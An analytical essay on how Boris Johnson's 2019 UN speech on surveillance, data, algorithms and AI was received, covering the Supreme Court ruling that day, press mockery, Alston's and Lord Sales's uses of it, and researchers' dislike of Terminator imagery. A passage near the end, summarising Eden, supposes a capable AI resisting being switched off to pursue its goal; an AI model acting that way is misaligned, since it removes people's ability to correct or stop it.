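# How Boris Johnson's 2019 UN speech on technology was received, then and after ChatGPT

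## What Johnson said, and the day he said it

Boris Johnson gave his first speech as British prime minister to the United Nations General Assembly on the night of 24 September 2019. That morning, the UK Supreme Court had ruled that he acted unlawfully when he had Parliament suspended. He spent nearly all of the speech on technology: sensors in homes and cities, the ownership of personal data, algorithms that make decisions about people and, briefly, artificial intelligence (AI). Listeners disagreed about how seriously to take it. The speech has since become interesting as a possible early warning, because governments became concerned about AI risk in 2023, after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT.

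### The ruling and the timetable

Prorogation is the formal suspension of the UK Parliament between sessions. According to *Proroguing parliament*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a think tank, the monarch orders it on the prime minister's advice, MPs get no vote on it, and it has lasted nine days on average since 2001. It is more drastic than a recess, when MPs stay away from the chamber but committees can still take evidence and ministers still answer written questions. Prorogation stops all of that, and most unfinished bills die.

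Johnson's prorogation was to last five weeks, until 14 October. Cowie and Cygan (2020), in *The Prorogation Dispute of 2019*, a House of Commons Library briefing, note that this was longer than any since 1930. The length mattered because Brexit, the UK's departure from the European Union, was due on 31 October, and Johnson had promised to leave on that date with or without a deal. Most MPs opposed leaving without one, and in April, against the previous government's wishes, they had passed a law forcing it to ask the EU for more time. They could not pass another law like that while Parliament was prorogued. The New York Times' *Boris Johnson Says Supreme Court ‘Was Wrong’* (2019) pointed out that normal business would not have resumed immediately on 14 October either, because ceremony and debate on the government's programme fill the first days of a new session.

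The government gave a different reason for the suspension. It argued that the session was already the longest in Parliament's history and that a new prime minister needed a Queen's Speech (the monarch's reading of the government's plans, which opens a session) to set out a fresh agenda. In the week before the suspension began, MPs rushed through another act, which required Johnson to request a three-month delay to Brexit unless the Commons had approved either a deal or a no-deal exit by 19 October.

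All eleven justices who heard the case, the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019), ruled against him. They held, without ruling on his motive, that a prorogation is unlawful if its effect is to keep Parliament from its constitutional work without reasonable justification. This one took away five of the possible eight weeks between the summer recess and exit day. The only evidence of a reason was a memo in which a Downing Street official explained why a Queen's Speech on 14 October would be desirable, but not why Parliament had to stop for five weeks beforehand, when preparing for one normally takes four to six days. The court declared the prorogation void, so in law the old session had never ended.

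The court sat at 10.30 London time, and the Law Gazette's live log (2019) recorded the result at 10.43, when it was not yet six in the morning in New York. *Another fine mess*, AP's account of the trip, describes Johnson's advisers in a hotel before dawn, taken aback by a defeat much worse than they had hoped for. Calls for Johnson's resignation started within a quarter of an hour. Joanna Cherry, the Scottish National Party MP who had pursued the case through the Scottish courts, made hers at 10.55. At 11.15 Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition Labour Party, speaking on stage at a conference, invited Johnson to "consider his position". The BBC's *Johnson faces resignation calls over 'unlawful' Parliament suspension* also lists the leader of the Liberal Democrats, a Green MP and Nigel Farage of the Brexit Party, who shared Johnson's wish to leave the EU but thought he should offer to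 resign. Few Conservatives agreed, though the BBC's political editor knew of one member of the government who did. Just after noon the Speaker of the Commons announced that MPs would return at 11.30 the next morning.

Johnson cut the trip short but kept to that day's programme. At a breakfast for business leaders, he said he strongly disagreed with the judgment and that the UK would leave the EU on 31 October regardless (Johnson, 2019, *PM speech at Hudson Yards business event*). He met other leaders, including Donald Trump, who told reporters that Johnson was "not going anywhere". According to AP, Johnson was still drafting the UN speech that afternoon.

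Johnson spoke in the general debate, the series of speeches national leaders give at the General Assembly each September. The debate ran late. Stubley (2019), in *Boris Johnson news*, a live blog for The Independent, reported that his speech was delayed until 2 a.m. in London, or 9 p.m. in New York. AP reported that he finished after 10 p.m. New York time, near the end of more than twelve hours of speeches. He spoke between Shinzo Abe of Japan and the head of Morocco's government, according to the verbatim record (United Nations, 2019). He was in the air within the hour, and City A.M.'s *Boris Johnson lands in UK as MPs prepare to grill him* reported that his plane reached London just over an hour before the Commons sat.

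### The speech in sequence

The government published the text of the speech the next day as *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019). In it, Johnson greeted a "faithful late night audience" and said that British prime ministers customarily come to the UN to defend the rules of a peaceful world. He gave a line each to shipping in the Gulf and to the Middle East, then moved on from diplomacy. He did not mention the court ruling, and critics soon called his choice of subject a distraction from it.

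Johnson wanted to talk about control. Print, the steam engine, aviation and the atomic age had all given people new tools, "Which we controlled", and he said that was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". His next sentence was about how hard it is to hide one's thoughts from Google, so in this part of the speech people were losing control of information about themselves. His wording sounds close to what AI researchers mean by loss of control, but they use the term for a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

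Johnson saw the danger in the internet of things, everyday objects fitted with sensors and network connections. He first acknowledged that there would always be a parking space for the electric car and that no bin would go unemptied. But he said the same equipment could keep "every citizen under round-the-clock surveillance". He imagined a future Alexa (Amazon's voice assistant) that only pretends to take orders, a mattress that monitors nightmares and a fridge that beeps for more cheese, each recording its owner's habits and storing the data where the owner cannot find it. He then compared the computing "cloud" to a thundercloud hanging over the human race, and said nobody could tell when it would burst.

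Johnson went on to say that people who tap at their phones all day are turning into a raw material, much as ancient plants turned into oil. He called data "the crude oil of the modern economy" and said nobody knew who should own the oil fields or have title to the money they produced, or who decided how to use the data.

He then asked whether machines, and only machines, should decide who can have a mortgage or insurance, or what surgery and medicines a patient receives. He worried partly that such a system could not make exceptions. "How do you plead with an algorithm?" he asked, and how do you make it see extenuating circumstances? He also worried that someone might have "insidiously programmed" the machines to fool or cheat the people who depend on them. He did not raise the possibility that a machine might come to deceive people without anyone having intended it.

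Johnson ended the opening run with censorship. He said that messaging services could delete offending words from every conversation in real time, and that this was already happening in some countries, which he did not name. He called the general pattern digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology by a state to watch, censor and control people, and described it as "an emerging reality". He then said he was giving the speech because Britain was a leader in technology and the unintended consequences of the internet had caught governments unawares. He ranked the internet above both print and the atomic age in importance, and compared it to nuclear power because both could do good or harm.

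At this point Johnson described a good future and a bad one for each of three technologies, beginning with AI. AI might bring robots that wash and look after the elderly, or "pink eyed terminators" that travel back in time to kill people off, a reference to the killer robots of the 1984 film *The Terminator*. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, might regrow livers and eyes, or it might bring "terrifying limbless chickens to our tables". Nanotechnology, which works at the scale of molecules, might beat disease or leave tiny robots multiplying in the crevices of human cells. Johnson did not say which future he thought more likely for any of the three, or how the bad ones would come about. The terminators were his only reference to existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

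After about five minutes of raising fears about technology, Johnson argued against such fears. He said poets had always had the gods punish invention. Zeus chained Prometheus to a crag for bringing fire to mankind, and an eagle pecked out his liver, which grew back and was pecked out again, for ever. Johnson compared this to Brexit "if some of our parliamentarians had their way". It was the speech's only reference to Brexit, and a joke at the expense of the Parliament that the Supreme Court had reopened that morning. He said people in 1829 had thought the human body would not withstand the speed of Stephenson's Rocket, an early steam locomotive. His present-day example was anti-vaccine campaigners. "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism," he said, and called himself "profoundly optimistic".

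Johnson supported his optimism with a list of examples, including medical robots smaller than a red blood cell, better cochlear implants, a London company's app that helps blind people find their way, a 3D-printed rocket engine, mobile payments for Africans without bank accounts, cheaper renewable energy and treatments matched to a patient's genes. The list did not mention AI by name.

Johnson then said his point was that the design of these technologies, and the values behind it, "will shape the future of humanity". The alternatives he described were an "Orwellian world" of censorship and control and a world in which technology threatens famine and disease "but not our freedoms". He linked this to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly had adopted seven decades earlier, and singled out its protections for opinion, privacy and the right to seek and pass on information.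 He feared the declaration would "mean nothing" if new technology did not reflect its spirit.

Johnson based his proposals on the observation that academic committees, company boardrooms and industry standards groups were "writing the rulebooks of the future" month by month. Standards bodies write the technical rules that products and networks follow, so their decisions can settle what a device is able to record long before any legislature considers it. Johnson wanted Britain and countries that shared its values to have a louder voice in such bodies. He also wanted the ethical judgements inherent in a design to be transparent to everyone. "Above all" he wanted a common set of global principles to guide the norms and standards for emerging technology. He proposed no treaty, no regulator and no limit on any particular technology, and none of his proposals was specific to AI.

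Johnson's one concrete offer was an invitation to a summit in London in 2020, where Britain would try to assemble "the broadest possible coalition" for the task. He also promoted the city, citing its weather, its Michelin stars and its technology sector, which he said employed perhaps half a million people.

### How long it was, and how much of it concerned AI

The news agency AFP reported that the speech lasted 20 minutes, in a story Dawn ran as *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019). The UN's recording, *United Kingdom* (2019), runs 16 minutes and 37 seconds. The time stamps in Rev's *Boris Johnson Speech Transcript* (2019) show Johnson starting nine seconds in and finishing just before the sixteen-minute mark, so AFP appears to have rounded up.

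The published texts also differ slightly, but not in ways that affect the argument. Johnson improvised in places, and the United Nations record includes an apology for his "slightly gloomy proem" (preface) that the government's version lacks. The UN record also spells out "Artificial intelligence" where the government printed "AI".

The official text is about 2,070 words long. The passage that begins with Google and ends with digital authoritarianism takes up a quarter of it, roughly 520 words. Nearly half of that passage is about surveillance in homes and cities, and the rest covers who owns data, decisions made by algorithms, and censorship. Including the later lines on the Orwellian world and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, surveillance, data and freedom of expression take up around 30 per cent of the text.

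Johnson said "AI" once and never said "artificial intelligence". His question about what AI will mean and its two answers total 28 words, just over one per cent of the text. By Rev's time stamps, he covered AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology in a total of about 45 seconds, then spent about 80 seconds on Prometheus and the voyage of Jason.

A reader today could reasonably call this count too strict, because a system that approves mortgages or chooses treatments is often an AI system even if the speaker doesn't call it one. Including the hundred or so words on algorithms raises the total to about 130, or six per cent.

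## The case that the speech was absurd or badly timed

Most of the reporters and comedians who covered the speech quoted the same few phrases about pink-eyed terminators, limbless chickens and a fridge that beeps for more cheese. They had two separate complaints. The first was that the imagery was silly and mixed real products with film plots, so nobody could tell what Johnson was warning about. The second was that a prime minister who had lost a court case that morning over suspending Parliament should not have been talking about fridges that night.

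### The imagery

AP's reporter began with those three phrases, under the words "Things the beleaguered British prime minister said", and went on to call the speech "a caffeinated screed". The article was less dismissive than these quotes suggest. The reporter described the speech as being about both the damage technology can do and "the glories it can hand humanity", and went on to cover surveillance, algorithms and standards bodies. The reporter was struck mostly by Johnson's manner, with its "staccato" delivery and jabbing hands.

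Short summaries left out most of the speech. The Daily Beast's *Boris Johnson to UNGA* condensed the AP story into a paragraph in which Johnson predicts that Google will have so much control over people that their fridges will beep for cheese. Johnson did not connect the two. He mentioned Google when talking about hiding one's thoughts, and the fridge later, in a list of household objects that record their owners' habits. Harper's Magazine's *Weekly Review* (2019) gave the speech one sentence, which mentioned only the fridge, the terminators and the chickens. Anyone who knew the speech only from summaries like these would reasonably have thought it was nonsense.

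Two writers went through the quotations one at a time. One was Tangermann, whose *5 Insane Quotes From Boris Johnson’s Bizarre UN Speech About Tech*, on the technology site Futurism, objected mainly to exaggeration. He agreed that smart assistants listen to practically everything their owners say, but he doubted that mattresses would monitor nightmares and found the language "needlessly inflammatory and cynical". He did not understand the reference to pink-eyed terminators, since the ones in the film have red eyes. He was least convincing on algorithms, where he did not address Johnson's question of whether machines alone should decide on mortgages, insurance and medical treatment. He instead said that computers were "Not even close" to taking away people's ability to "call the shots".

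The other was Dawson (2019), whose *Boris Johnson predicts a dystopian AI future in surreal UN speech* appeared in the culture magazine Dazed. Dawson pointed out that synthetic biology means redesigning living things for useful purposes, that a limbless chicken would be no use in the wild, and that Johnson had in effect described a chicken nugget. Dawson also had to ask colleagues what the fridge line meant, and learned that it referred to fridges that reorder food when stocks run low. Dawson's confusion is decent evidence for the complaint, because Johnson's wording had made a fairly ordinary product idea unrecognisable. Dawson accepted that technology poses "moral and ethical dangers" but thought neither Johnson nor Trump talked about them "remotely intelligently".

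Boing Boing (2019), a blog about technology and culture, made the best version of the argument, which was that science fiction readers can tell a cautionary tale from a suggestion for public policy and Johnson could not. A novelist can leave out how the killer robots came to exist, but someone proposing policy has to say how a danger would arise, roughly how likely it is and what would reduce it. Johnson did none of this for the terminators, and a government can't prepare for a threat that depends on time travel. The image also made the points around it somewhat less credible. Voice assistants that record people were already on sale in 2019, but a listener who heard about them a few minutes before the time-travelling robots might well have dismissed both as fantasy.

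Boing Boing quoted the novelist Bruce Sterling at length, though Sterling's view was more mixed than the blog's. He said he could have written the speech for a politician in *Distraction*, his 1998 satirical novel. But his comments also suggest that much of the absurdity came from the venue. He thought an audience at South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Texas, "would have just nodded thoughtfully" and been pleased that a major leader was so up to date.

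Reporters also cited the audience's reaction as evidence. AFP, in a story carried by Dawn, described "laughs and baffled looks" and said Johnson had "struck a light tone on a serious subject". Gizmodo Australia compared his delivery to a young child's book report and thought the delegates showed "a mixture of amusement and concern". ITV News' *A curious end to a strange day* (2019) reported some laughter in the hall but said the diplomats looked less impressed on television.

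I would not put much weight on those faces, and neither should anyone else.

The hall was largely deserted by the time Johnson spoke, according to AFP, and ITV News explained that earlier speakers had overrun by about two hours. The delegates on camera were the few who had stayed to the end of a very long day. Some were listening through an interpreter, and ITV News doubted that this kind of humour works well in simultaneous translation. AFP also reported that his Brexit joke got a laugh, so some of the laughter was what he wanted. None of these reporters quoted a delegate.

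The New World's *American TV host takes on Boris Johnson’s bizarre speech to the UN* describes a segment about the speech on The Daily Show, an American satirical programme then hosted by Trevor Noah. Noah called it "a weird speech to give at the UN" and compared Johnson to a scruffy preacher. He imagined delegates from Britain's former colonies hearing a British prime minister object to being taken over and killed. He then half conceded that Johnson had a point by showing robots made by Boston Dynamics performing gymnastics. This kept the subject on killer robots, although most of the speech was about surveillance and data.

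### Churchill's chickens

Johnson's reference to chickens may have come from Winston Churchill. Gizmodo's *Was Boris Johnson Trying to Quote Churchill During His Dystopian Chicken Speech* notes a resemblance to an essay in Churchill's 1932 collection *Thoughts and Adventures*. Churchill predicted that people would escape "the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" for its breast or wing, and would grow those parts separately in a suitable medium. He expected the new foods to be practically indistinguishable from natural ones. This is now called cultured or lab-grown meat, which Tangermann also guessed Johnson meant.

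Gizmodo said it didn't know whether Johnson had Churchill's passage in mind. The evidence that he did is his lifelong admiration for Churchill, about whom he published a book in 2014. The match isn't exact, since Johnson's chicken without wings reverses Churchill's idea of wings without a chicken. Johnson also used the image to frighten people, whereas Churchill welcomed the prospect.

Churchill did fear other possibilities he discussed in the same essay, including artificial workers grown under glass, an idea he took from the play *Rossum's Universal Robots*. "Our minds recoil from such fearful eventualities," he wrote, and he worried that the Soviet Union might make such creatures to obey the state. Gizmodo's writer compared this with the terminators. It seems closer to Johnson's warning about digital authoritarianism, because both concern the danger of a government using technology to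 get obedience.

If Johnson was alluding to Churchill, the chickens were less random than they sounded. But the allusion still communicated poorly, because he gave listeners no hint of the source, and even a sympathetic one would have needed to know a 1932 essay to recognize it.

### Four headlines

Keeling (2019) collected four British headlines about the speech in *The British media failed to address the other disgraceful moment Boris Johnson*, an article for the left-wing site The Canary. The headlines are a small test of what the press thought was newsworthy, since each could lead on an image, the Brexit joke or one of Johnson's proposals.

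The Mirror's headline covered only the joke: "Boris Johnson compares Brexit to having your liver pecked out by an eagle". The Mail also led on the joke, then added the chickens and the terminators. The Independent called the speech "bizarre" and led on the chickens, followed by the eagle. The Guardian led on the terminators and the chickens, and presented the speech "in quotes", as a list of quotations. None of the four headlines led on a proposal or mentioned surveillance, data, algorithms or the summit Johnson had invited everyone to.

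Keeling chose these four headlines to show that the press had missed what she considered the real story, Johnson's hypocrisy, so they cannot show how the British press as a whole covered the speech. By contrast, UN News (2019), the UN's own news service, put the call for global standards in its headline. CNN (2019) found the speech "at times rambling" but began its account of the content with transparency, pluralism and digital authoritarianism.

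A headline is also a poor guide to the article under it. Dawn ran AFP's story under a headline about chickens and killer robots, but the story reported both the proposed guidelines and the London summit. Still, the terminators and the chickens took up well under a minute of the speech, and many more people see a headline than finish the story.

### The timing

Fewer writers made the second complaint outright. Dawson did, asking why Johnson was inventing "weird, pointless technologies in his brain" when he could be recalling Parliament and resigning. The point about Parliament was out of date by the time Johnson spoke, because MPs were already due back the next morning, but he could still have resigned.

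Gizmodo Australia's writer said Johnson was known for changing the subject when things went badly, and asked whether he was trying to draw attention away from his troubles at home or was "sincerely worried about time travelling deathbots". Those troubles included the suspension of Parliament and an allegation that he had directed public money to a female friend, over which AP noted that he denied wrongdoing. Butler (2019), in *Boris’s fake Don Quixote lances scrutiny of dark AI arts*, a column for the South African site BusinessLive, alleged instead that Johnson's clowning deflected scrutiny of his own plans to use algorithms to get around the democratic process.

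Others mentioned the speech and the ruling together without claiming a connection. After listing Johnson's odd phrases, AP named subjects he had not addressed "with any substance", including Brexit and the ruling. AFP and CNN each noted that he had not mentioned the ruling, but neither suggested a motive. Tangermann called the timing "a real head-scratcher" and said no more about it.

The Daily Beast suggested that readers might forgive Johnson for being "a little distracted", and Noah joked that "the Brexit pressure is getting to Boris". Neither explanation fits well with the theory that the speech was a deliberate distraction, which would require Johnson to have been thinking clearly about the next day's news.

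Johnson discussed the ruling elsewhere that day. He disagreed with it at the business breakfast, where Merrick (2019), in *Boris Johnson’s New York speech stumbled on even after Supreme Court struck*, heard him refer to an "adverse" judgment. Asked about it again beside Trump, he said that he respected the court, that he disagreed "profoundly" with its decision and that it had been "entirely right" to plan a Queen's Speech, according to the White House transcript. He left the ruling out only at the General Assembly, and a defender could say that a dispute about the British constitution was no concern of the delegates there. But Johnson weakened that defence by comparing Brexit to the torment of Prometheus and blaming "some of our parliamentarians". Dawson took him to be casting himself as a victim of bullying by MPs.

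Johnson also appears to have chosen the subject before he lost the case. In a preview of the trip, which Gulf Times reprinted, the Guardian said officials had billed the speech as covering "the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence" and "British values". The Guardian wrote that Johnson would arrive "today" and that the court had yet to rule. He flew on Sunday 22 September, so the theme was public at least two days before the ruling.

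The briefing may have been a little earlier. Woodcock (2019), in *Brexit*, a report The Independent published on the Saturday morning, quoted a senior official in nearly the same words as the Guardian's preview, which suggests that both papers drew on one briefing. Woodcock did not mention AI. Nor did AP's preview, which ran as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boris Johnson heads to UN, urging world to see beyond Brexit* and said only that Johnson would discuss "British values". The case for an earlier plan therefore rests mainly on one sentence in the Guardian, but that sentence is clear and rules out the simplest version of the charge, that Johnson turned to technology only after he lost in court.

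A more careful critic could reply that the government knew a ruling was coming. Woodcock reported that it would probably arrive while Johnson was in New York, and Merrick wrote that Downing Street had been expecting to lose. Johnson's advisers may have liked the idea of a speech about technology because it was so far from Brexit. No evidence has emerged that they chose it for that reason, and if they did, it worked badly, because AP, AFP and CNN all mentioned the ruling within their first few sentences.

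AP reported that Johnson was drafting the speech on the Tuesday afternoon, hours after the judgment, so he had time to add a sentence about the ruling but did not. The critics have a stronger case against that omission than against his choice of subject.

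## The case that the warnings deserved a hearing

Some who covered the speech ignored the jokes and asked whether Johnson's warnings were true. Within two months, a UN human rights expert and a UK Supreme Court judge had also seriously cited his remarks on algorithms. Others agreed with the warnings but thought Johnson was the wrong person to give them. AI researchers had an older, narrower objection that killer robots are a misleading picture of what could go wrong.

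### Reporting the substance

UN News put a "dystopian digital future" in its headline and summarized the speech roughly in order, from Google to the London summit, without mentioning the fridge or the chickens. But it opened by saying that Johnson had talked mainly about "the looming threat of artificial intelligence run amok". He had barely mentioned AI, so this sympathetic report also exaggerated how much of the speech was about robots.

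Two trade publications ignored the robots and led with the summit. Computer Weekly's *PM invites global leaders to discuss ethics in tech* quoted the call for global principles at length. ITPro's *Boris Johnson summons world leaders for tech summit* noted that details, including the date and objectives, were "thin". Its reporter asked the government for more details but had received no answer by publication.

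Jazz Shaw of Hot Air, a conservative American blog, declared himself a fan of Johnson on technology and told readers not to blame the prime minister when their refrigerators produced a limbless chicken. He was joking for much of the post, but he also pointed out that McDonald's had that week begun letting people start job applications through Alexa or Google Assistant. Shaw wondered what else the assistant might pass on to the employer, such as old tweets or how often the applicant saw a doctor. He had no evidence that any assistant did this, but his concern is a fair illustration of Johnson's complaint that nobody knows who decides how data is used.

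### Checking the claims against real cases

Verdict, a technology news site, made the most systematic attempt to match the speech to events. Its writer concluded that Johnson's language "isn't too much of an exaggeration" of the questions governments faced, and supported this with three main cases of varying quality.

The writer supported the warning about round-the-clock surveillance by citing Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who leaked documents about mass surveillance in 2013. The leaks are good evidence that states will collect data in bulk when they have the technology. They concerned phone and internet traffic, so they don't show that anyone was watching through lamp posts or mattresses. But Johnson had said only that sensors "could" be used this way, and the leaks make that easy to believe.

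The writer cited Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent, to show how valuable data could be. The case fits Johnson's worry about who holds the rights to data, but has little to do with his warnings about household gadgets.

China's social credit system is the loosest match. Verdict cited it in answer to Johnson's question about automated decisions, saying the system had blocked the sale of millions of transport tickets. That supports Johnson's warning about digital authoritarianism, but it doesn't show a machine deciding anything alone, and the article gave no example involving a mortgage, an insurer or a hospital.

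Better evidence on algorithms came from Philip Alston, an independent expert who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty. Seventeen days after the speech, Alston (2019) summarised Johnson's warnings in *Extreme poverty and human rights* and wrote that they "resonate strongly" with what was happening in welfare systems. In Australia, the government had matched records automatically and sent out vast numbers of debt notices, with very high error rates. Alston also cited a report that a faulty algorithm in Sweden had stopped payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people.

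He also gave the question "How do you plead with an algorithm?" a practical meaning. A claimant may miss an appointment because a relative urgently needs care, or not understand a letter because of a disability. A human official can take that into account, but a system that applies its rules mechanically often doesn't. These cases show that Johnson was describing a problem that already existed, and they make Futurism's dismissal of his question look weak. They all concern welfare, though, so they don't prove that lenders or hospitals were making the same mistakes.

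Alston's views on remedies support Johnson much less. He argued that technology companies had embraced ethics codes and other non-binding standards to avoid regulation, and that these codes mention human rights but omit the substance of human rights law. He wanted governments to impose legal duties on the companies. He did not discuss Johnson's proposals for common principles and standards, but his argument counts against relying on them.

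The judge was Lord Sales, one of the eleven justices who had ruled against Johnson on the morning of the speech. In a lecture that November, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Sales, 2019), he repeated Alston's summary of Johnson's warnings and explained why pleading with software is hard. Laws, like code, are rules written in advance. Aristotle saw that no legislator can foresee every case, so he wanted whoever applies the law to adjust it to fit its purpose. Computer code usually leaves no room for that. Sales borrowed a comparison with the card game patience, in which a player can choose to break a rule with real cards but not in the computer version.

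Sales thought AI might eventually learn to recognise hard cases and refer them to a human, but said "we are not there yet". Until then, he wanted outsiders to examine systems at the design stage and people to be able to challenge individual decisions afterwards. He gave the speech one sentence and expressed no opinion of it as a whole, so he can't be counted as an admirer.

### The charge of hypocrisy

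Keeling, whose article for The Canary collected the mocking headlines, thought Johnson was "right on the money" about surveillance, but she was angry that he belonged to a government doing what he described. Her main example was the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which became law while Johnson was foreign secretary. By her account, it makes internet providers store a record of their customers' browsing, opens those records to a long list of officials, and lets the security services hack devices and collect data in bulk. She quoted Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, calling it the "most extreme surveillance law ever passed in a democracy". She also objected to a government plan to have technology companies build in a way for states to open encrypted messages.

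The act has companies log the browsing of people whom nobody suspects of anything, which is uncomfortably close to Johnson's picture of devices "minutely transcribing your every habit". His defenders have a partial answer, since the act requires a judge to approve warrants for its most intrusive powers, and Johnson had not opposed all surveillance but had asked for "the right balance between freedom and control".

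Keeling also cited Dominic Cummings, Johnson's senior adviser, who had directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit in the 2016 referendum. She said that Cummings had bombarded voters with misleading adverts and bragged about his use of data, which made it hard to take Johnson's concern about machines programmed "to fool us". Cummings had indeed written that he hired physicists to work with data and build software for the campaign. New Statesman (2016) made fun of that account, comparing it to a rejected screenplay about a "crack team of physicists". If the magazine was right to doubt how clever the operation was, the software matters less than Keeling implied, but her complaint about misleading adverts doesn't depend on it.

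Butler's charge that Johnson planned to bypass democracy with algorithms has some background in Cummings's own writing. According to the London Review of Books' *The Dreamings of Dominic Cummings*, his last blog post before he joined Johnson ran to about ten thousand words and lamented the primitive technology available to help ministers. That is evidence that he wanted to govern with more data, but it is far from a plan to get around voters.

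The trade magazine Computer Weekly gave a more immediate example, setting the proposed summit beside allegations that the government could use personal data from Gov.uk, its main website, to target political messages. Alison Pritchard, who ran the service responsible for the site, had said the previous week that there was "nothing sinister" about gathering user information to improve services. ITPro reported that the data was anonymised and that she denied any targeted advertising. She conceded that this was "a really difficult space to operate in".

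None of this makes the warnings false. Whether a voice assistant can record its owner doesn't depend on who says so, and Keeling's argument assumes the danger is real, because Johnson's government could not contribute to a danger that didn't exist. Listeners could also check what Johnson said about sensors and algorithms for themselves, without relying on his word.

Johnson's record matters more for his proposals. He was inviting other governments to London to agree principles under British leadership, and they had reason to ask whether Britain would follow those principles at home. The critics also found a gap in the speech. Johnson said that censorship was happening in "some countries" and presented Britain, with others who shared its values, as the answer, but Keeling's examples came from Britain, and most of the algorithmic failures Alston cited came from other democracies. Alston said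 explicitly that Johnson's warnings applied to Universal Credit, the UK's benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. He did not call anyone a hypocrite, and his is probably the most useful version of the criticism because it concerns a system that the prime minister had the power to change.

A year later, the British government cancelled school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to help set grades instead. The results were so widely disputed that ministers abandoned the system. Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", as The Conversation's *Time to ditch Dominic Cummings' technocratic mechanical vision of government* notes. The episode suggests that his government had learned little from his question to the UN about how to plead with an algorithm, though it can't show that he was insincere in 2019.

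### Why AI researchers dislike the Terminator

Johnson had already received advice on this point. Around the time he took office, the Daily Mirror asked seven experts what he should do as prime minister. One was Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival. He wrote that Johnson "doesn't need to worry about the Terminator" but should worry about what terrorists and criminals could do with AI. He imagined Iran threatening a British ship in response to a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI, of Johnson threatening Iran. He also expected AI to make cyber-attacks and drone attacks cheaper. As precedents, he cited the WannaCry virus, which brought the National Health Service to a standstill in 2017, and the single drone that did the same to Gatwick Airport a year later.

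Johnson did almost the reverse at the UN. He brought up the terminators and never mentioned deepfakes, cyber-attacks or drones. The closest he came was asking whether someone had programmed machines to cheat people. He did follow Belfield in one respect, by saying that Britain should lead on the subject with its allies.

Verdict, though sympathetic, called the terminators a "lazy cliche" that AI and robotics academics despise and tabloid newspapers love. It named no academics. Some surely dislike the image because they think the whole idea of catastrophe is silly, but researchers who take extreme risks seriously also object to it, arguably for stronger reasons.

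In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a think tank called the Sapience Project, Eden (2016) argued that policymakers should take seriously the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the *Terminator* films, such a system hates people and sends robots to kill them. Eden wrote that nearly all careful writers on the subject reject this story because it assumes that a machine would spontaneously develop human hostility. They think the danger is that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people.

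In the argument from indifference, engineers give a system a goal that leaves out something people care about. A weak system does little harm this way, because people notice and correct it. A very capable one might do great damage while pursuing its goal, without any ill will. Some of the theorists Eden cites add that such a system may tend to preserve itself, since it can't reach its goal if somebody switches it off. People could then lose control of it even if no armed robots were involved.

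This makes Johnson's contrast between helpful robots and terminators misleading. It implies that the two are easy to tell apart, but if the danger is indifference, it could come from a system that somebody built to be helpful. Governments would miss that danger if they looked only for hostile robots. They would need to know how engineers specify and test a system's goals, and whether people can still stop the system once it is running.

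The films also make the subject easier to dismiss. Eden complained that critics often attack film plots, and even attribute them to researchers who have rejected them, instead of answering anyone's actual reasoning. The cliché therefore hurts researchers who fear extinction more than those who don't. Eden still credited some science fiction with improving people's understanding of AI, and noted that scientists including Stephen Hawking had used films to introduce the topic.

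### The missing specialists

No named AI researcher, digital-rights group or standards specialist appears to have published a direct response to the speech in September 2019, though some may have commented on social media. In *UK Prime Minister's Speech on Humane Technology*, a thread on a forum for ethical technology enthusiasts, one British technology worker called the speech excellent and was shocked to have seen no commentary from the UK technology community beyond headlines about its odd references and its avoidance of Brexit. Others in the thread doubted that Johnson meant what he said.

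Specialists were working on the same subjects. Eight days before the speech, Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy group Big Brother Watch, said that policymakers had "arrived so late in the discussion" of facial recognition (Big Brother Watch, *Real-time face surveillance will test British tolerance for cameras*, 2019). Johnson similarly said that the internet had caught governments unawares, but Carlo was talking about British police forces. In October, Human Rights Watch (2019) published rights groups' support for Alston's report. In November the roboticist Alan Winfield, who helps write technical standards, told a meeting of engineers that "All standards embody a principle", which is close to Johnson's point that standards bodies make ethical judgements. Winfield's *Ethical Standards in robotics and AI* (2019) also listed a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, so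 engineers had already begun work on something Johnson was asking for.

These people agreed with parts of what Johnson said, but none of them was responding to him, so their views don't amount to an expert verdict on the speech. Their silence about it is also hard to interpret. They may have found the speech trivial or agreed with it, and many may not have noticed it because it came on the day of the Supreme Court ruling. When a later prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech about AI in October 2023, the University of Oxford (2023) published its experts' comments the same day, but by then AI was a much bigger story, and it was Sunak's main subject.

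### Was it a speech against technology?

In *Why do British politicians have so little to say about technology?*, an article for Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, Weiss (2022) took the speech's warnings as a sign of something wrong with the government. He opened with the speech and said that it pointed to "a wider scepticism" in government about the benefits of technology. He also cited a minister's campaign to get civil servants back into their offices, and the criticism of online teaching at universities.

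The quotation he used doesn't support this very well. He joined Johnson's line about Google to a later one about a "cold and heartless future" in which computers say yes or no, and presented the result as a prediction. But Johnson had asked whether people were "doomed" to that future. In the optimistic half of the speech, Johnson spent around 330 words on technologies he admired, nearly two thirds as many as on his opening warnings. He closed by predicting that technology would help to "vanquish killer diseases" and eliminate famine.

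Johnson and Weiss both praised treatments tailored to a patient's genes, and both expected new technology to help with climate change. Weiss has a stronger case when he complains more broadly that the government was busy regulating technology and had few specific plans for using it. Johnson's hopeful examples were mostly things that scientists and companies were already doing, and he didn't commit his government to any new use of technology in public services.

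## Whether the speech anticipated the AI concern of 2023

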